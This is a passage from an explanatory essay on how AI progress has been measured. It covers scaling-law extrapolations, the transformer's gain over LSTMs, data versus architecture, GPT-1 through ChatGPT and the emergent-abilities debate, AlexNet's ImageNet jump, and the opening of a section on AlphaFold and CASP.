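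His caution about the exact figures is justified. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight GPUs. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 compute level of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is tens of thousands of times what such a model uses. Extrapolating that far greatly magnifies any small error in an exponent. When they made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while holding fixed the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The two main changes still accounted for most of the gain across that range. So the finding that progress came mostly from a few changes is much better established than the figure of 352.

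### Was the LSTM a fair opponent?

If better tuning would have made large LSTMs improve faster, the transformer's gain is smaller than it looks. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap, because they found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers had spent years learning to scale transformers. They did try adding a second layer to the LSTM, which made results worse at every size, and dropout, a standard LSTM technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, which also made results worse. On the other hand, their models read only 128 pieces of text at a time, which could have hidden some of the transformer's advantage because transformers may benefit more from long texts.

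*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) poses a more radical challenge. It compares transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned recurrent network, using 672 models trained with budgets from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. At equal compute, the xLSTM had the lower loss throughout. Several of the researchers, including the LSTM's co-inventor Hochreiter, work at NXAI, a company with a stake in the design, but the comparison reaches much larger scales than Gundlach and colleagues' did. It shows that recurrence itself was not the obstacle, so the transformer's measured gain is over the recurrent networks people had, not the best ones possible. It doesn't show that the LSTMs of 2017 could have kept up, because the xLSTM processes a text in parallel during training and alternates its recurrent layers with the same kind of small network that follows attention in a transformer.

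A different doubt concerns mixture-of-experts designs, whose gain Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature as 2 times and treated as constant. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, estimated a gain over dense transformers of 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and more than 40 times beyond 10²⁵. Earlier researchers had found that the advantage fades in larger models, which Krajewski and colleagues attributed to training models of every size on the same amount of text. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and also found that the gain grows with compute, but estimated it at only about 7 times at 10²² FLOP. They tested this prediction with a model that used 0.85 billion parameters at a time, and it matched a dense model with 6.1 billion.

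The two teams disagree widely about the size of the gain, but if they are right that it grows with compute, then progress measured against dense transformers was greater than zero. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also concludes that Gundlach and colleagues understated how much progress depends on scale. But in Krajewski and colleagues' estimate, the gain only doubles while compute rises 100,000-fold, so it grows far more slowly than the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

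### How much came from data

None of these experiments varied the training text, which may have mattered more than any design change after 2019. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) pointed out that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data to find out where the gains came from.

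Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public dataset, then trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 transformer, to OLMo 2. The datasets ranged from web pages that Reddit users had recommended to a much larger collection that a trained classifier had filtered. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Better data improved scores as much as 12.0 times more compute would have, and better model recipes as much as 3.7 times more.

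This doesn't contradict the large gain from the transformer, because even the 2019 recipe was a transformer. It confirms that later design changes brought modest gains at small scale. Patel and Han add that much of that work made very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits, and that compute efficiency was not its main purpose.

The figure for data probably depends on scale too, but in the opposite direction. Small models have little capacity and benefit from carefully chosen text, while large ones can learn from almost anything. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a 670-million-piece sample of the web and on five filtered versions of it. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough. Small tests would therefore exaggerate the value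 of filtering, just as they understate the value of the transformer. But Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for their full collection of 240 trillion pieces, leaving the data unfiltered becomes the best choice only at around 10³⁰ FLOP, thousands of times more than the largest training runs of 2025. Below that scale, filtering can still be worth doing even after it has lost much of its advantage.

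The choice of benchmarks also matters, because training on text that resembles the test questions raises scores without necessarily making a model better at anything else. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach guesses that better text gave only a 2 to 4 times gain over this period when the amount of text is held fixed. He attributes much of the apparent gain to developers training later models once on more text, instead of repeatedly on the same limited text as they had with GPT-2.

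### Steady progress or steps

At a fixed small scale, progress since 2019 looks steady. Gundlach examined a public contest to train a model of GPT-2's smallest size to a set loss as fast as possible. The records imply that efficiency has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since GPT-2. Most records beat the previous one by a modest factor, and none relied on a change that clearly becomes more valuable with scale.

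At the frontier of compute, the best evidence suggests that progress came in steps, with two changes supplying most of the reconstructed gain. Ho and colleagues' data are at least compatible with this. When they allowed the rate of progress to change once, they found that it was markedly faster after the start of 2017 than before. But cut-offs in other years made little difference, and they did not consider the evidence strong.

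The transformer's 77-fold gain equals eight years of progress at the 1.7-fold yearly rate for image recognition, or about four years at Ho and colleagues' faster rate for language models. Both fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but the 77-fold figure is an extrapolation, and nobody has a reliable rate for language models before 2017. A more direct comparison gives a similar gain. Ho and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown's finding that a transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, though that figure also includes three years of other improvements, such as attention.

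The transformer was a large improvement in method, but few could have measured its full advantage when it appeared. In models small enough to train cheaply, the gain was less than tenfold. The rest appeared over several years as developers paid for larger training runs, so a trend fitted to those years makes one design change look like a steady stream of new ideas.

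## How smooth improvement came to look sudden between GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Between 2018 and 2020 OpenAI trained three transformers, each more than ten times larger than the one before. Researchers could predict how loss would keep falling, but not what a model would be able to do at a given loss. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released to the public for free in November 2022, was a descendant of the third model.

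### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

In 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced the model now known as GPT-1 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They kept only the decoder of the transformer, with about 116 million parameters by the published specification, and trained it to predict the next piece of text in over 7,000 unpublished books. They then trained it briefly on labelled examples of each task, a step called fine-tuning. It beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 tasks. On a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, it scored 86.5%, against 77.6% for the previous best. The result mattered mainly to specialists, because anyone who wanted to use the model had to fine-tune it first.

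GPT-2 followed in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes it as a direct scale-up of GPT-1, with 1.5 billion parameters and more than ten times the training text. It could answer questions, summarise and translate without any fine-tuning, though far less well than specialised systems. It also set records at predicting text, but how large the improvement looked could depend on the measure. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the record perplexity fell from 99 to 8.6, while the record accuracy rose only from 59.2% to 63.2%.

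The press noticed GPT-2, partly because OpenAI withheld the full model for fear of misuse. MIT Technology Review followed the staged release, which began with a version 8% of the full size and ended with the whole model in November 2019. OpenAI had also said it expected performance to improve further with more compute and data.

GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. A user could now teach it a task by typing a few examples, with no further training. It could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic this way. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous technology writer Gwern, reports that the announcement met with "remarkably little interest from researchers". The public took some notice once OpenAI let a limited number of outsiders try the model. Standard benchmarks may partly explain why researchers showed so little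 interest. Gwern points out that GPT-3's scores on several of them would not lead a reader to expect the jokes and stories it could write.

### What the scaling laws predicted

Kaplan and colleagues, whose rule for dividing compute between parameters and text later needed correcting, had published a more durable finding in January 2020. Loss falls as a power law as compute grows. For models trained like GPT-3, the fitted curve was:

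loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here *C* is compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. In the formula, ten times more compute always cuts the loss by about 10%. It has no term for irreducible loss, so it must fail eventually, but the GPT-3 results showed that it still held for models several orders of magnitude beyond those that Kaplan and colleagues had measured.

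Gwern argued that this should have alarmed AI forecasters. GPT-3 was by far the largest network anyone had trained, and the curve had not begun to flatten. It had cost perhaps $5 million and used what he considered an obsolete design, so a company or government could easily afford a model a hundred or a thousand times larger. It also had abilities that nobody had designed. Yet experts who had spent years arguing that brute force could not work carried on as before, and he knew of few who had admitted a mistake. He challenged anyone still certain that human-level AI was decades away to name the task or number that would change their mind.

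He was surprised too, having expected the returns to diminish by about 100 billion parameters. Even so, he called the decade's progress "easily predicted" for anyone who had listened to the right people, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1998 expected affordable computers to rival the human brain in the 2020s. That part of the argument is weak, because it is easy to identify the right people afterwards.

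His case is stronger on loss than on abilities. He calculated that a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would have a loss of about 1.24, but he didn't know what such a model would be able to do, and he knew of nobody who did. He also overstated how far the loss had already fallen. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, because he had used base-2 logarithms for GPT-2 and natural logarithms for GPT-3. With natural logarithms for both, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 and the fall was roughly a quarter, though the two figures come from different text and aren't directly comparable. Forecasters in 2020 had good reason to expect further progress, but they had no way to predict a model's abilities from its loss.

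### How a steady fall in loss can produce a sudden ability

Smooth improvement can look sudden partly because of how probabilities multiply. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and one mistake spoils the result. If a model gets each step right independently with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step (−ln *p*) | Average number of steps right | Chance that all 20 are right |
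|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.223 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 19.8 | 82% |

Between the second row and the last, accuracy per step rises by 9 percentage points and success on the whole task rises by 70. A researcher who measures single steps sees a good model get slightly better, while a user who only wants the finished answer sees a model that usually failed begin to succeed most of the time.

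Small test sets make the change look even sharper. A model with a 1.2% chance of success on each attempt has about a 30% chance of failing all 100 attempts, and the researcher would then record a score of zero. Real models also depart from the assumptions because their mistakes can be related, and a model that notices and repairs its own errors will do better than the figures in the table.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

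Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and some forms of translation as examples. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), many people took the term to mean that abilities could not be forecast at all.

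GPT-3's arithmetic is a standard example. OpenAI had also trained smaller versions for comparison. Ganguli and colleagues (2022) reported that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters scored 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, scored 80%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the suddenness may come from the researcher's choice of metric. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* reproduces one of their tests, in which models add four-digit numbers. Scores stay low and then shoot up if only a perfect answer counts, but the same models improve gradually if the researcher counts the edits needed to correct each answer.

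The same reasoning applies roughly to GPT-3. If an answer has three digits and a model gets each one right independently, scores of 8% and 80% correspond to 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. This rise is much gentler but still large. It also occurred between two models that differ more than 13-fold in size, with no model in between, so nobody knows how steep the curve was.

Windows on Theory accepts the mathematics but disputes that it makes all emergent abilities a mirage. The post compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump rises a little with each week of training, while her chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to near certainty within a short period. A coach can track her progress better by measuring height, but whether she can clear the hurdle still matters. Much useful work requires a long chain of correct steps, and before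 a model has solved a task, researchers may not know how to divide it into steps they could track. If they find a smooth metric only afterwards, it is too late to use it to forecast the model's success.

#### Thresholds in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how long they had trained. This explains why a small model trained on plenty of text can have an ability that researchers once saw only in large ones.

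On eight of the task sets, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were exam questions and school mathematics problems, with one set of each in English and one in Chinese. On MMLU, the English exam set, models with a loss above 2.2 were right about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing among four options. This threshold can't be compared with GPT-3's loss of 1.73, because the training texts differ.

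Du and colleagues then checked whether the metric caused the turning point. For the two exam sets, they replaced accuracy with the probability a model gave to the right answer, and with the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. The turning point remained at the same loss. They suspect it comes from the difficulty of the questions, because a reading test with the same multiple-choice format but easier questions had no turning point.

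These continuous metrics may still conceal some progress. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) followed individual questions through each stage of scoring. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and three wrong ones 3%, 1% and 1%, with the rest going to other text. A larger model gives them 4%, 5%, 1% and 1%. The loss on the right answer has dropped from 3.91 to 3.22, but the same wrong answer still has the highest probability of the four, so the larger model also scores zero on the question.

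They measured the effect on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. For about 90% of the questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with compute (a coefficient above 0.75). When they compared the right answer's probability with those of the wrong options, the correlation was that strong for only 40% of the questions, and scoring by accuracy weakened it further. The Brier score hardly helped, because it also depends on the wrong options. A model could therefore give steadily more probability to the right answers while its scores stay flat, even on the Brier score, one of the metrics Du and colleagues chose to rule this out.

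The two sides disagree less than it appears. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo have good evidence that a sharp rise in a score need not reflect a sharp change inside the model. Du and colleagues have good evidence that, on some hard tasks, earlier scores can't be used to predict when scores will start to rise. The second finding matters more to forecasters, but once one model has crossed a threshold, they can use the scaling laws to estimate when another model trained on the same text will reach it.

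### Forecasting scores from compute

Since 2025 researchers have become much better at predicting benchmark scores, at least for models that already do better than chance. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments at Apple and fitted a simple formula to the results. If *Q* is accuracy, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, then:

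−ln *Q* = A ÷ C^α

A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula produces an S-shaped curve. Each time compute grows enough to halve the left-hand side, a score that starts at 1% rises to 10%, then to 32%, 56% and 75%. The researchers fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2 percentage points. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, the set of English school mathematics problems that Du and colleagues also used. But the fit left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. The formula therefore could not predict when an ability would first appear, only how fast it would grow.

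A model that never solves a problem can still give the correct solution higher and higher probability as it improves, so this probability can show progress before the success rate does. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, 2025) compared ways of predicting success on problems where a model must write out its own answer. Fits based on compute were stable only when they used models within about 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the largest, while fits based on the probability that models gave to a correct reference solution were stable over about five orders of magnitude.

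van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, went further by making the benchmark easier. They gave models part of a worked solution, or hid some of its words, or let a stronger model influence the choice of each next word. Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, even in models that scored near zero without it. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7% on GSM8K. Without help, models stayed at the noise floor until about 10²² FLOP.

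Helping a model by giving it part of the solution also turned out to be roughly interchangeable with giving it more compute. If half the solution raises a model's score as much as a hundred times more compute, then a small model's score with that help indicates how a model with a hundred times more compute will score alone. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted one curve to compute and help together, then set the help to zero. Using only models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model with a thousand times more compute to within 3 points of the true figure, 25.9%. A standard fit to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP barely improved it. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the new method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

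This is the best evidence so far that an apparently sudden ability can be forecast well before it appears. The method works only for a test that somebody has already written and solved, so it could not have forecast most of what surprised people about GPT-3 in 2020, which was not on any test. The most accurate forecast also needed a stronger model to supply the hints.

The other limit is that developers keep changing what they do after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used results from about 7,000 models to estimate the highest score developers could realistically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, this score stayed almost the same from one period to the next. In mathematics it kept rising, so a forecast from compute alone would soon have been too low.

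### InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the public

Training after pretraining also shaped what the public saw in 2022. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, and users often struggled to get what they wanted from it. In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts. A second network learned to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the model to produce answers that this network rated highly. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Developers could use these models through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI did not market them to the public.

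ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training early that year. For the fine-tuning, it used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with some added conversations. It did not give the model's size. AIwire (2022) noted that OpenAI had not previously announced GPT-3.5, so even people who followed the company's news could have missed the intermediate step.

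The people who built ChatGPT did not regard it as a leap in ability. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike of OpenAI said the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. His colleague John Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference between the models, but that ChatGPT was easier to use. On those benchmarks, there was no jump in November 2022 to measure with AI Impacts' method.

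The response to ChatGPT was far larger. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that more than a million people tried it within five days, a number Facebook took ten months to reach. Before the launch, OpenAI was a small business, with projected 2022 revenue of just under $30 million.

Instruction training alone can't account for this, because InstructGPT had it ten months earlier and attracted no such crowd. The chat window, free access and conversational training data all arrived together, so their separate contributions can't be measured. But Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that the conversational data had a big positive effect, which suggests that the change went beyond the interface and free access. Zhang and colleagues' later comparison supports this. Models fresh from pretraining scored close to the best that further training could achieve on tests of knowledge,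 but fell far short on tests of following instructions. Knowledge benchmarks would therefore have missed much of what made ChatGPT useful to people who had never written a prompt.

OpenAI had the best view of the underlying progress but did not predict the public's reaction. According to Fast Company Middle East, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote that the company had seen developers enjoying conversations with the model on a test page. But Greg Brockman, its president, told Kahn that early testers were unsure what to talk to ChatGPT about, and that the company set it aside for a while to build chatbots for particular professions. Schulman remembered the testers as more positive. Altman later said he would have expected about a tenth of the excitement.

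In 2020 Gwern thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would change many organisations' research plans, let alone start an arms race. By late January 2023 Google had reportedly declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and Microsoft had announced an expanded partnership with OpenAI that included up to $10 billion in new capital.

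## AlexNet and the return of neural networks in 2012

In 2012, the image-recognition network AlexNet produced a jump in performance that was measured in its field's yearly contest. ChatGPT, by contrast, drew an enormous public response without a measurable jump on standard benchmarks. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built AlexNet and entered it under the name SuperVision. Within a year, most teams in the contest were using similar networks.

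### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Its makers took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words, found pictures through web searches and paid people online to check them. By 2012 it held 14,192,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012). From 2010 the organisers ran an annual contest on 1,000 categories. In 2012 entrants had about 1.28 million training images, and the organisers tested their systems on 100 new images per category.

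A system could make five guesses for each photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which none matched the label. ImageNet allowed several guesses because a photograph may show more than one object, while its label names only one. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%.

| Year | Entry | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC-UIUC, winner | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
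| 2011 | XRCE, winner | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | ISI, runner-up | Hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, supplied images only | Neural network | 16.4% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, with extra training images | Neural network | 15.3% |

In the official 2012 ImageNet results, AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. People usually cite 15% for AlexNet, but that figure is a less fair comparison because it relied on additional images from the full ImageNet collection. With either figure, AlexNet led by around 10 percentage points, whereas the winning error had fallen by only 2.4 points the year before.

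The test photographs changed each year, so an easier set could have explained some of the improvement. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) ruled this out with a test of a similar network on the 2010 photographs. The network had an error rate of 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 winner and 25.7% for the best result published between that contest and the paper.

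AlexNet beat the runner-up in nearly all categories of object, according to ImageNet. Its accuracy on weasels was 52 percentage points higher, while the runner-up's largest advantage in any category was 6 points. AlexNet also won the contest's other main task, which required a system to draw a box around the object as well as name it. Its error on that task was 34.2%, compared with 50.0% for a team from Oxford, but it had no advantage on the 239 categories whose objects were hardest to locate.

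### What had built up before 2012

The other five teams in the 2012 classification contest all relied on features that people had designed. Researchers wrote procedures that described small patches of an image, for example by the directions of the edges in them. The system combined each image's descriptions into one long list of numbers, about 270,000 in Oxford's case, and trained a fairly simple classifier on these lists. Most of the learning took place in the classifier, so the system could not learn a better way to describe the patches.

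A neural network can learn its own features, usually through backpropagation, which traces an error back through the layers to work out how each parameter should change. Backpropagation became popular in the 1980s, but Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote when they republished their paper in 2017 that it had not met its advocates' very high expectations. Yann LeCun nevertheless used it from the late 1980s to train convolutional networks, a design suited to images, to read handwritten digits. His best-known network, LeNet, dates from 1998.

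Around 2009, researchers gained two resources that LeCun had lacked in the 1990s. They began to train large neural networks on GPUs, which cut training times sharply, and ImageNet supplied far more labelled photographs than earlier collections.

Convolutional networks then started to win contests. In January 2011 entries from IDSIA, the Swiss laboratory where Dan Cireşan and Schmidhuber worked, led the first stage of a contest to recognise German road signs. Their best accuracy was 98.98%, according to the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)*. Pierre Sermanet of LeCun's laboratory came next, 0.01 percentage points behind, with another convolutional network. Cireşan and colleagues won the final that summer. By 2012 the lowest error rate on a standard set of handwritten digits was below 0.3%, close to human performance.

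This progress was public, but vision researchers had reason to doubt that it would carry over to ordinary photographs. Road signs and digits come in a few dozen types at most, and people designed them to be easy to tell apart. ImageNet had 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog, photographed from all angles and against many backgrounds. ImageNet's published results for the 2010 contest were also discouraging. Only one entry's description mentions a neural network. That entry used the network to compress hand-designed features, and its error was 98.8%, barely better than chance.

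### What AlexNet combined

AlexNet had 60 million parameters in eight layers, the first five of them convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of parameters, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results. Suppose each row of a 3 × 3 filter is (−1, 0, 1). Over a patch whose rows are all (0, 0, 1), dark on the left and bright on the right, the total is 3. Over an evenly bright patch it is 0. This filter therefore detects vertical edges. Training sets the numbers, so nobody has to design the filter.

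Applying the same filter across an image lets a network recognise a pattern wherever it appears, with far fewer parameters. Each filter in AlexNet's first layer covered 11 × 11 pixels in three colours and so needed 363 parameters, while a unit connected to every value in a 224 × 224 colour image would need 150,528. Later layers applied filters to the output of earlier ones, so they could respond to combinations of edges and then to larger shapes.

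After each layer except the last, AlexNet applied a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Older networks, including early recurrent ones, often used the sigmoid function σ, which flattens out for large inputs. At an input of 5, its slope is only about 0.007, so almost none of the training signal gets through. A ReLU has a slope of 1 for any positive input, which made training much faster.

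A network with 60 million parameters can easily memorise its training images instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. To prevent this, Krizhevsky and colleagues used dropout in two of the last three layers, which switched off a random half of the units in those layers at each training step so that no unit could depend on particular others. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, but without it the network overfitted substantially.

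Krizhevsky and colleagues trained the network on two GPUs for about a week. Hinton's group had only recently developed dropout, the newest component, but the core of the design was more than twenty years old. Earlier researchers had lacked enough labelled images and computing power to train such a network, and both had arrived within about three years. This is an example of an overhang, a stock of unused resources or ideas that a later step can exploit all at once. An overhang fits the evidence better than steady, unnoticed progress, because the contest results before 2012 show no sign of neural networks gradually improving at recognising ordinary photographs.

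### How large the jump was

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* concluded that AlexNet was not more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. It used the contest's error rates from 2010 to 2012, so the earlier trend was based on a single change, from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011.

There is too little data to tell what shape the trend had, so AI Impacts tried three measures. The raw error rate had been falling by 2.4 percentage points a year. AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4 points, to 16.4%, which equals 3.9 years of progress at the earlier pace. One year of progress was expected, so AlexNet was about 3 years ahead of the trend.

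AI Impacts argued that cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so it also used the logarithm of the error rate and its reciprocal (1 ÷ error). By these measures, AlexNet was 4 and 6 years ahead of the trend, respectively. All three figures are below ten years, so AlexNet did not qualify as even a moderate discontinuity. Grace added that the trend was very short, which would make it harder to call any departure from it robust.

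This trend may exaggerate how fast the older methods were improving, because the best of them did slightly worse in 2012 than in 2011. If we instead draw the trend through the best entries with hand-designed features in 2010 and 2012, AlexNet's lead grows to between 10 and 17 years, enough for a moderate discontinuity on at least two of the three measures.

The 2013 results weaken this reply. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* includes an entry from the National University of Singapore that used a "traditional framework" and had an error of 22.4%. A trend from 2010 to 2013 puts AlexNet's lead back at 4 to 6 years.

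| Earlier trend based on | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners of 2010 and 2011 (AI Impacts) | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| Best hand-designed features, 2010 and 2012 | 10 years | 13 years | 17 years |
| Best hand-designed features, 2010 and 2013 | 4 years | 5 years | 6 years |

The last row seems the best guide, because it covers the longest period and does not depend on one disappointing year. It still rests on only two data points, and the Singapore team may have learned something from AlexNet's success. A longer record might also change the answer, but the earlier PASCAL VOC contest, which began in 2005, set different tasks, so its scores can't simply extend the ImageNet trend backwards. On the available evidence, AlexNet was a jump of perhaps four to six years of progress. That is large for one entry in an annual contest but small compared with the jumps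 of a century's progress that AI Impacts found elsewhere.

### The change in what researchers worked on

Convolutional networks spread quickly after this drop in error. One of the six teams in the classification contest used one in 2012, and at least 12 of the 18 named entrants did in 2013. Much of the change came from newcomers, since the number of entrants had tripled, but some established teams also switched.

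Oxford used only hand-designed features in 2012. In 2013 it entered a convolutional network, which had an error of 17.7%, and an improved version of the older approach, which had an error of 23.1%. Combining them reduced the error to 15.2%, so the older features still contained information that the network had missed. A University of Tokyo team that included members of the 2012 runner-up kept to the older approach and had an error of 24.4%.

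AlexNet was also easy to copy. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, released free software that reproduced its results to within about one percentage point. Adobe's team started from the published paper and enlarged the network. The winner, Matthew Zeiler's company Clarifai, reached an error rate of 11.7% with the supplied images by averaging several networks. One of these had 65 million parameters, only slightly more than AlexNet, and took ten days to train on a single GPU. Much of the improvement therefore came from refining the design, and little from enlarging a single network.

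*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rates as 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. Some called the 2015 result "superhuman", but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* notes that the 5.1% human error rate it was compared with came from one person, the better of the annotators tested.

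From 2012 to 2015 the winning error fell by about 40% a year, compared with 8.5% between 2010 and 2011. A single year's change is a weak basis for the earlier rate, but the difference is large. AlexNet's lead equaled a few years of progress at the earlier rate, and the networks that followed it cut the remaining error by more than three-quarters in three years. The arrival of so many researchers and faster hardware probably both contributed to that later drop, but their effects can't be separated using the contest results.

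The compute needed to match AlexNet also fell. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold drop, which built up over many designs from 2012 to 2019. That figure does not measure the compute-equivalent gain of AlexNet itself, which would require knowing how much compute the older methods needed to reach an error of 16.4%. The best of those methods was still 6 points short a year later, and it is not clear that more compute alone would have closed the gap.

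## AlphaFold and the protein-folding contests of 2018 and 2020

ImageNet's contest was only two years old when AlexNet won it, so the earlier trend is hard to establish. Researchers who predict the shapes of proteins have held a contest since 1994, and its results jumped twice, in 2018 and 2020. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind produced both jumps with two quite different systems, both called AlphaFold.

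### The problem and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take years. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) reports that public databases held 180 million sequences but only about 170,000 structures. In theory, the sequence should determine the shape, so a computer should be able to predict the shape from the sequence. But by one estimate a typical chain could take 10³⁰⁰ shapes, too many for a computer to try them all.

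In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but some may have "predicted" structures they already knew. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes how John Moult and other scientists responded by founding CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Every two years, the organisers collect proteins with unpublished structures and send the sequences to the competing teams. Assessors then compare the predictions with the real structures without knowing which team made each one.

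The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and check the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. GDT is the average of the percentages of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, a little less than the width of an atom. A random prediction scores about 20, and one with the right overall shape about 50. Moult considers a score of around 90 competitive with experiment.

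Many proteins have a relative of known structure that teams can use as a template, but the hardest targets have none. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had entered his own system that year, writes that the best scores on hard targets were basically flat for about ten years before 2012. They rose slightly in 2014 and substantially in 2016.

### Contacts from correlated mutations

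The improvement after 2012 came from using a pattern that evolution leaves in protein sequences. Related species carry slightly different versions of the same protein. If two amino acids touch in the folded chain, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Two positions that change together across many species are therefore probably close together in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain.

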